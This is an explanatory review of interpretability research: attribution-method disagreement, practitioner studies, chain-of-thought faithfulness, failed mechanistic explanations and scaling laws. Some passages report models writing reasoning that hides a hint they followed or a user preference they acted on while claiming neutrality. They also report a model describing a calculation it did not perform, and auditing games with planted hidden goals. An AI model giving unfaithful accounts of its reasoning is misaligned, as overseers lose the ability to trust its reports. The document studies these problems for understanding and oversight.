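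The researchers also measured disagreement directly by applying six attribution methods to several models. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words had the same rank in both.

In one study, researchers showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, roughly half from industry and half from universities, and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons people gave did not involve checking either explanation against the model. In about a third of the answers, people chose an explanation because of the method that produced it, for instance because the method was newer or had a better theory behind it. In another third, they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. In almost a quarter, they said that the attribution methods SHAP and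 LIME were better suited to tabular data.

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them followed a personal rule, such as using a favorite method, and five had no way of deciding between the explanations. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's statement that 86% had no principled approach therefore refers to 12 of 14 people.

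Practitioners understood part of the problem. In the interviews, 24 of the 25 correctly said that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable. Two correct attributions can even rank the features differently, as they did in the income example when the background group changed.

The practitioner therefore has to decide what they want to know before choosing a tool. If the question is whether this applicant would have got the loan without the bankruptcy, they can remove it from the record and run the model again. That requires no attribution method, although the edited record has to make sense. (Removing the bankruptcy but leaving in the debts that a court wrote off, for example, could describe a person who doesn't exist.)

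*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods give more similar results. Such models may be easier to explain, but a team that has trained for agreement can no longer treat agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

### When explanations help

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain, rather than ignoring explanations out of habit. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong.

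On easy mazes, adding an explanation made no difference to how much people relied on the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes, people who received an explanation relied on wrong answers less than people who received only the AI's answer. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to check. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

The theory could explain some of the poor results among practitioners, although finding the exit of a maze is very different from debugging a model. Checking a SHAP plot takes much longer than glancing at it, and the participants in the 2024 experiment earned nothing extra for correct answers. An engineer who has to fix a fault before a launch has much more reason to investigate. Kaur and colleagues accept that paying for performance might improve results, but suspect that the payments would have to be large for people with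 full-time jobs.

Better explanations and simpler models can also help. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a study of image models with 42 participants, the explanation method affected how accurately people answered, and the new method's advantage did not depend on their machine-learning expertise. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people found it easier to predict a model's outputs when it used fewer features. In the same experiment, however, showing people too much of a model's workings could make them more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

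None of the three studies of practitioners tested people on models they had built. The participants worked with small tables of familiar facts, such as age and ticket price, and had about an hour or less to get to know the data. Someone who had filled in the missing ages might have immediately recognized the jump at 38. But people who know a model well may also be quicker to explain away oddities. The studies also don't cover language models, whose inputs can run to thousands of words, or tools that read a network's internals.

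The pneumonia case is still the best example of what a readable model can do for the people who build it. Caruana and colleagues, reading graphs of the same type as the one that showed the jump at 38, treated odd patterns as a reason for further investigation. (Caruana was also one of the researchers in the 2020 study.)

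## Reading a model's own account of its reasoning

SHAP and similar tools return numbers that a practitioner has to interpret. Language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which look much easier to understand. Many current models write reasoning text (also called chain of thought) that works through the problem before they answer. A user can also ask for a post-hoc explanation, which is a justification written after the answer.

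A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of the input for the next piece. Reasoning written before an answer, unlike an explanation written after it, can therefore influence the answer, and usually makes it more accurate on hard problems. But reasoning can help a model reach an answer without being a complete or correct account of why the model gave that answer.

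Engineers now read this text when they debug. Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026), in *Useful but Unwieldy*, surveyed 26 people at a large technology company and 10 students about the reasoning text of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and fix software. They also interviewed four of the 36. Several ignored the text as long as the code worked, because it was too long or read as if the agent were "talking to itself". When the output was wrong, they went back to the text to find the cause. The survey recorded opinions, so it can't show whether reading the text led anyone to the right cause.

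### Confidence rose much more than accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested simulatability with 28 student volunteers. Each participant saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer, and a changed version of the question, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer the changed version. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, either reasoning text or a post-hoc justification.

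Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The table shows the share of correct guesses for each type of change. Each figure is based on 100 guesses.

| Change to the question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Stronger or weaker word, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
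| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

Hong and Roth have thin evidence for their conclusion that explanations help people anticipate what a model will do. With 700 guesses in each phase, a difference of 2 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.6 points, even if we treat every guess as independent. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice could account for some of the change in either measure.

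Like a self-rating out of 7, a confidence rating of 4.38 out of 5 is not a probability. If 1 means 50% and 5 means 100%, with even steps between them, the two averages become 78% and 92%, both far above the actual accuracy. But that conversion is arbitrary, and another could make the same people look underconfident. Participants also rated how well they could "reason about" the model's answer, and an explanation gives people more to reason about.

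We therefore can't tell from the study how overconfident people were. If they rated their understanding too low at first, some of the increase was justified. Still, their ratings rose a great deal while their accuracy barely changed, from about 61% without explanations to 63% with them, so the two ratings can't both have been accurate.

The participants' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also answered the new question, and misled participants when they were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a plausible detail can turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

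The researchers also had language models do the guessing, and the explanations appeared to help them much more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. On one set of questions, an explanation raised the weaker model's score from 48% to 81%, mostly because it attempted 91% of the questions instead of 57%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. A team that used an AI judge to check whether its explanations help people could easily get a result that is far too favorable.

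### Which sentence mattered

An engineer who reads reasoning text to find a fault has to work out which earlier sentence led to a later one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took text that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving 15 school math problems, deleted one sentence, and had the model regenerate a later sentence with randomness switched off. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one counted as a cause.

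Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions, with a bonus for the best scorers. Each question asked which one of four earlier sentences in a model's reasoning was a cause of a later sentence, and a hint showed how the later sentence would begin if that cause were removed. Participants averaged 29%, against 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer didn't help, and participants' expectations of how well they would do were unrelated to their scores.

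In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a suggestion to start with the components

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious one because it contains the number. Without C, the model starts to write about what it should find first instead of listing the next fact. Without B, it still writes that each sprint is 60 meters, presumably because the original problem also contains that number.

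This example also shows a weakness in the method. When two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, so both can seem irrelevant even if the model needs the fact. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to deletion methods in general. A person who chose B may have been right that the model used the length of a sprint, and wrong only about what deleting one mention of it would do. Changing 60 to 70 in B alone, and then everywhere, would show whether the model used the length.

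Repetition can't explain every mistake, though. In a problem about sheep, participants most often chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which the text repeats later. But the correct answer, the sentence saying that Seattle has 20 sheep, also repeats earlier text, and deleting it still changed the next step. Participants also had instructions to predict the effect of deleting a sentence, so they failed at the task they were given, whether or not that effect is a good definition of cause.

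On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Agreement within a team about what a piece of reasoning text means is therefore not strong evidence that the team is right. Participants' accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, so skill at reading one model's text may not transfer to another's. There were only 50 questions in total, so both accuracy figures could change with a different set.

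Du and colleagues measure importance without deleting anything. They restart a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and count how often it reaches the same final answer. If the count jumps after a sentence, that sentence mattered. On one geometry problem, the text contained two similar sentences in which the model suspected a mistake and went back to check. The first made no difference. The second, which uncovered a sign error, raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. (This method has a blind spot of its own, because a necessary step scores zero if the model was almost certain to write it.)

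The readers in this study were language models, not people, and without special training they were poor at finding the important sentences. Trained readers did better on text that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of sentences they ranked highest, 55–60% were important, compared with 8–16% in text that ended in a right answer. This is mildly encouraging for engineers who read the text only after a failure. But the important sentence was often easy to spot in text that ended in a wrong answer, because the model made up its answer in the last step.

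### What the text leaves out

Careful reading can't help if the cause is missing from the text. The usual way to detect omissions is to plant a hint, and *CRoS* (2026) describes a strict version:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Add a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning text acknowledges the hint's influence.

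*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backward from the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

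More recent measurements show that how often a model's reasoning text acknowledges an influence depends heavily on where the influence comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or through a tool that fetched it from emails, notes or other records. For answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning text stated a decision to follow it.

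All 15 models stated the decision less often for information fetched by a tool than for information in the user's message, and less often for implied preferences than for stated ones. Qwen 3.5-9B stated it 90–97% of the time when the user's message gave the preference outright, but only 10–15% of the time when the model had to infer the preference from fetched emails or Slack messages.

In one example, a user asks GPT-OSS-120B for arguments to make at a county meeting about resettling Afghan refugees, and a tool returns the user's earlier messages, which are sympathetic to refugees. The model's reasoning text contains a call for balance but no mention of the messages or the user's preference, yet its answer is a one-sided case for accepting the refugees. When the researchers substituted conservative messages, the model produced arguments for the other side, again after reasoning in favor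 of neutrality. An engineer who read only the reasoning would conclude that the model had tried to be fair.

A text that mentioned the preference without stating a decision to act on it counted as a failure, so a rate of 10% doesn't mean that the other 90% of texts hid the preference completely. An AI judge scored the texts, and a second judge gave higher rates for every model but confirmed the main differences. When Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of each piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer, disclosure didn't reliably improve. The gap in unreported influence between fetched information and user messages narrowed in seven models but widened in four.

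Reasoning text is probably more informative when a model can't do the task without it. Gema and colleagues note the argument that a model must write out its steps when a chain of dependent calculations is long enough, but they add that their own task may not require this. A model can slant an answer toward a user's politics without writing out any reasoning. An engineer tracing a 20-step calculation therefore has better reason to trust the text than one asking why a chatbot took a certain tone.

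### What carries over to engineers

If a model's account of its reasoning leaves out a cause, engineers can't find that cause by reading the account any more than other readers can. A correct answer doesn't show that the account is faithful either, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between faithfulness and correctness. But the 15 models in the study of preferences all have publicly available weights, and the rates may differ for the closed models that many companies use.

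The results on how well people read these accounts are less certain to apply to practitioners. Most of Hong and Roth's students often used language models, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. In the study by Levy and colleagues, the 68 participants familiar with reasoning text scored 29% and the 12 who were not scored 30%. Even with so few people in the second group, familiarity is unlikely to raise scores by more than about 5 percentage points.

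However, familiarity with reasoning text is different from daily experience with one model. Neither study tested people on a model they had built or a fault they needed to fix, and participants could not consult logs or rerun the model. An engineer who regularly checks guesses about the same model, rather than only reading its text, gets the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, and might learn to read that text better than these participants did.

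A small change to the prompt can test an explanation of a model's mistake. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Gemma 3 misread a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so the inputs 10 and 2 give results from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. With the inputs renamed a and b, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Names such as "upper" and "lower" brought the error back, which shows that the names were misleading the model.

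An investigation like this, with several such edits, costs about one or two dollars. Gemma wrote no reasoning text in this case, but Karvonen and colleagues also studied models that do, and found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even with the text available. Engineers can still use the text to decide what to test first. If Gemma had written text that pointed to the rounding, they could have removed the rounding, kept the names, and checked whether the mistake went away.

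## Expert explanations of mechanism that failed later tests

Most participants in these experiments were students, lay users or practitioners who had an hour or less to study a model. Researchers who specialize in how neural networks work have also accepted explanations that failed later tests, even though they know more and can spend months on one question. Four well-known cases date from 2015 to 2023. They are well known because the explanations failed, so they can't show how often specialists are mistaken, and nobody recorded how confident the researchers felt. But the papers record what evidence convinced people and which tests contradicted the explanations.

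### Why batch normalization works

Batch normalization is a step that engineers insert between the layers of a network to speed up training. The computer processes training examples in small batches. For each number $x$ that a layer passes on, the step subtracts the batch's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and rescales the result with two learned parameters:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

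In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the method and argued that it speeds up training by reducing internal covariate shift, their term for the change in a layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. This shift forces each layer to keep adjusting to new inputs.

With the method, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps, and a group of networks trained this way made fewer errors than human raters on a standard test. The explanation fit the older finding that networks train faster on normalized inputs. Three years later the paper had more than 6,000 citations, and its explanation was the most widely accepted one. But faster training shows only that the method works, not why, because any correct explanation would have to predict it.

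Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization speeds up training by making each layer's inputs more stable. They added random noise just after the normalization step and changed its mean and spread at every training step, which made the next layer's inputs less stable than in an ordinary network without batch normalization. If stable inputs were the reason for the speedup, it should have disappeared, but the network trained almost as well as before and much better than an ordinary one. The noise was strong enough to matter, because the same amount stopped an ordinary network from training at all.

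Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the best direction of change for one layer's weights shifted when the earlier layers updated, in case the mean and spread of the inputs were the wrong thing to measure. Batch normalization often made this shift larger.

*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) proposed that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so that training can safely take bigger steps. The original explanation was that it stabilizes the distribution of each layer's inputs. The paper proved the smoothing effect under certain conditions, but why the method works remained an open question. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that part of the benefit may come from separating the length of a weight vector from its direction.

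Engineers could use batch normalization successfully while wrongly believing that it worked by keeping each layer's inputs stable. The mistake would have mattered more to someone designing a replacement, who would have tried to preserve that stability. Santurkar and colleagues found other kinds of normalization that trained networks about as well, even though they made the inputs shift more than in a network with no normalization.

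### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, a variant, discards negative values as it works back through the network. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlights the bird, a viewer might naturally conclude that the classifier based its answer on the bird.

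Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its reasoning should change. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized. In maps from two other popular methods, the signs of the values changed almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird from the input image.

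In another test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images that looked much like some of the saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges this test, reporting that the outcome depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The task probably matters because, in a photograph of a single bird, a method that only traces edges will highlight the bird whatever the network does. Guided backpropagation may therefore be useful for some tasks, but it is still a mistake to judge a saliency map by eye on single-object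 photographs, where doing so is most tempting.

### A neuron with three meanings

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

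The researchers then labeled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was random or contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. Two people examined each set. The table shows how often both saw a pattern.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest score on a random mixture of neurons | 33 | 82% |
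| At random | 29 | 14% |

A random mixture of neurons produced patterns as often as a real neuron did, though there is no reason to expect such a mixture to stand for anything. The patterns were real. BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the possible activity, so the sentences that score highest in any direction are likely to be close neighbors and to resemble one another. It is a mistake to conclude that a neuron detects a topic because its ten highest-scoring sentences share that topic, and testing the neuron on a second dataset exposes the mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions that did seem to keep their meaning across datasets.

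### Changing behavior through the wrong part

All three explanations relied on observation, but intervening on the network seems a better test. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activity of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activity with the saved activity. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component apparently matters for recalling locations. Researchers can also patch a single direction, which is a weighted combination of a component's neurons.

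Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can produce the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

$h_3$ alone determines the network's output on any normal run. Changing $h_1$ has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ could affect it but is zero on every input. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activity from a run on 5, along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching $h_3$ would also give 5, so a researcher who looked only at the output could wrongly conclude that the network normally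 uses $h_1$ and $h_2$ to compute it.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences that name Mary and John and then break off just as John gives something to somebody. The right next word is "Mary". A computer search found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed little. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the main channel between layers did much better, with 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

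Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the search method, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They consider the directions in question a real part of how networks spread information across neurons. They also noted that the suspicious patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they took as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a job, so a component that consistently moves the model halfway to another answer is worth noticing.

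Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that $h_3$ also fails the removal test. They calculate that removing the ineffective part of that direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. The drop depends on leaving the direction shorter after the removal. At full length, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction in this tiny network can affect the output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, and the comparison within GPT-2 is better evidence.

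The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Patching the suspicious direction shifts the model toward the wrong name, but that alone can't establish that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. The same gap between what an intervention can do and how the model normally works may explain why editing a fact in a language model can succeed even in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

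### Many explanations fit the same network

In each case, more than one explanation fit the evidence, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination. Faster training could have come from more stable inputs or from a smoother loss. A highlighted bird could have meant that the network relied on the bird or that the highlighting method traced edges in the image.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined how bad the problem is in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same answers, through different intermediate steps.

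The researchers found many parts of the network that could each reproduce its behavior perfectly, and several valid interpretations of the same part. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the network, and each matched it perfectly in several different places. Perfect scores on the field's own tests therefore did not identify a single explanation, even for a very simple function.

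Several explanations of the same thing can all be true, as when a chemist and a cook each explain why bread rises. Méloux and colleagues made this less likely by fixing both the behavior and the type of explanation, so that the candidates disagreed about what happens inside the model. They acknowledge that one could instead ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the model. That is enough for a practitioner who claims nothing more, but two explanations that agree on every input tested so far may disagree on the next one.

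Large networks can also contain backup parts that take over when a researcher disables another part. The behavior then continues, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the disabled part did nothing. Interventions can therefore hide a part's real role as well as suggest a false one.

Underdetermination explains why a wrong explanation can fit the evidence, but not why people accept it. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer a single coherent account and dislike leaving a question open. Someone with these preferences tends to stop at the first explanation that makes sense, much as users of SHAP plots picked the answer that stood out. Specialists plausibly do this too, but nobody measured it in any of the four cases.

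### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed related to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect, 1,000 such tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

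*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, and looked for internal activity related to whether each review was positive. They found many apparent relationships. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could also tell positive from negative reviews better than chance.

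Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak relationships, as it does for the salmon. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it may be real. A random network responds differently to "wonderful" and "terrible", so its activity can contain information about the review even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Being able to predict sentiment from that activity with a probe therefore doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

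The proposed safeguard is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on copies with random weights, and to take a finding seriously only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also scramble just one block of layers, or use a copy from partway through training, to learn where or when a pattern arises.

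*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with a random copy of the network a low bar. The comparison can show that a method finds patterns where there are none, but it can't show which explanation is right when several fit the trained network. Méloux and colleagues, for example, found two algorithms for XOR in a network that had learned the task.

### Tools on behavior that nobody planted

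Karvonen and colleagues asked a more practical question: does reading a model's internal activity help anyone predict what the model will do? They needed a large supply of odd behaviors with tested causes, so they automated the search:

1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time.
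3. Have Opus suggest causes and test them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, rerunning the model 30 times after each edit.
4. Have an AI judge score how well the experiments support the explanation, and discard the weaker cases.

This process found Gemma's mistake about randomNum(max, min), which almost disappeared when the inputs had neutral names. The other edits are just as informative because they tested rival explanations.

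| Change to the prompt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed "offset" | 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Surrounding code removed | 93% |
| Comment added saying what each input does | 73% |

Gemma made the mistake just as often without the 50 lines of animation code around the function, although blaming that code would have been reasonable. Neither name caused many errors on its own, so the pair seems to have misled the model by suggesting a range. Karvonen and colleagues still don't treat their written explanations as the truth, because many are probably incomplete, and they count only the measured effect of each edit.

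They then gave AI predictors a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about the activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into features with short labels. The table shows each predictor's AUC, which is the chance that it rated an edit that caused such a change above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

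| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers got the same result with a second target model and without their quality filters. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools and found none. The researchers had helped develop two of the three tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

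The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the name to Gemma itself and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Changing it eliminated the behavior, as the predictor without the autoencoder had expected.

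The tools' descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. An AI judge checked 479 cases in which the edit had worked and found such a statement from the natural-language autoencoder in only 3. The predictors had to guess the connection, much as a person would.

Karvonen and colleagues found evidence against a common defense of the tools, that they suggest causes nobody would have thought of. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed a cause, and described each behavior, without the cause, to two older Claude models. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In every case, each Claude model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least six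 of ten attempts.

Practice with feedback worked better than reading activity. After training on about 37,000 edits with known results, the small model Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of edits to its own prompts about as well as Opus 4.8 did. In a separate comparison, another model trained on the same kind of data about Qwen did equally well, so Qwen probably learned from the examples rather than from any special access to its own workings.

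These results are limited because the predictors were AI models, not people, and could only read the activity, not change it. The behaviors also had causes in the prompt that anyone could find by editing it. Engineers most need such tools for questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so.

### When a behavior was planted

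The same kinds of tools have clearly helped in auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden habit or goal and an auditor tries to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to traces that fine-tuning leaves in the model. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for example, the word's meaning may be active inside the model even though the word appears nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can list the concepts that are active just before the model replies and pick out the one unrelated to the conversation.

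That strategy would not have helped with randomNum, because the names "max" and "min" were already visible and the question was which of the many things in the prompt had caused the error. So a team that has tested a tool on planted behaviors has good reason to use it to search for hidden training, but much less reason to trust it to explain an ordinary mistake.

### Explanations that held up

Some explanations of mechanism have held up, such as the Python translations of the Breakout network and the circuits in OpenAI's language models whose weights are mostly zero. Those networks were unusually readable, but Anthropic's tools also showed that Claude, a large model not designed to be readable, had described a calculation it apparently had not done. One of the four published cases that Karvonen and colleagues checked also concerns ordinary behavior. A model writing a rhyming couplet already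 represented a candidate for the final word at the end of the first line.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes steady progress from finding circuits for simple tasks in small models to extracting features from models with billions of parameters. It also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using this work for safety.

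Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that most of the successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. They tried the standard methods on a messier problem, in which an AI agent based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B browsed live websites and had to choose each action from a list. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that was not on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't contain.

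A probe could partly predict these errors before the agent had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80. Pushing the model's activity along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. But the researchers could not trace the errors to particular components. They tried many ways of strengthening some components and weakening others, and the best fixed only 8.9% of the errors. Patching was also difficult, because it needs two prompts that differ in one respect, and a good and a bad action usually came from different pages, tasks and histories.

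The correction also lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions. A company could use the correction to make the agent more reliable, as long as it retested after every format change, but its engineers still couldn't explain why the agent invents search boxes.

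## Predicting what training will produce

When several explanations fit the same network, a person who already knows how the network behaves can pick whichever one agrees with the facts, but a person predicting the behavior before training can't. If an engineer predicts that a fine-tuning run will make a chatbot ruder and it becomes more polite instead, the engineer was wrong about the effect of the training data.

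Someone who claims to know what a set of examples does to a model ought to be able to predict how the model will behave after training on them. A wrong prediction is stronger evidence against that claim than a correct one is for it, because an engineer who has watched 50 similar runs may predict the next one from habit, without knowing what in the data produces the result.

### What scaling laws predict

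Practitioners can predict one result of training very well: the loss of a large language model, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate loss to the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind published a well-known version in 2022:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

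$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since nobody can predict every word another person will write. Researchers train many small models, fit the five constants to the results, and calculate the loss of a large model before training it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

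The formula implies diminishing returns. Hoffmann's team estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.34. Since $10^{-0.34}$ is about 0.46, making a model ten times larger removes 54% of the second term. Making it ten times larger again removes only another 25% of the term's original value.

The constants hold only for a given training method and kind of text. A better method changes them, and engineers can't use the formula to predict when someone will find one. They can therefore predict the next run in a series closely and still be badly wrong about next year's models.

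Engineers also can't infer much about a model's behavior from its loss. Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so a model could become hostile in one conversation in a hundred while its loss barely changed.

### Which of two ideas will work

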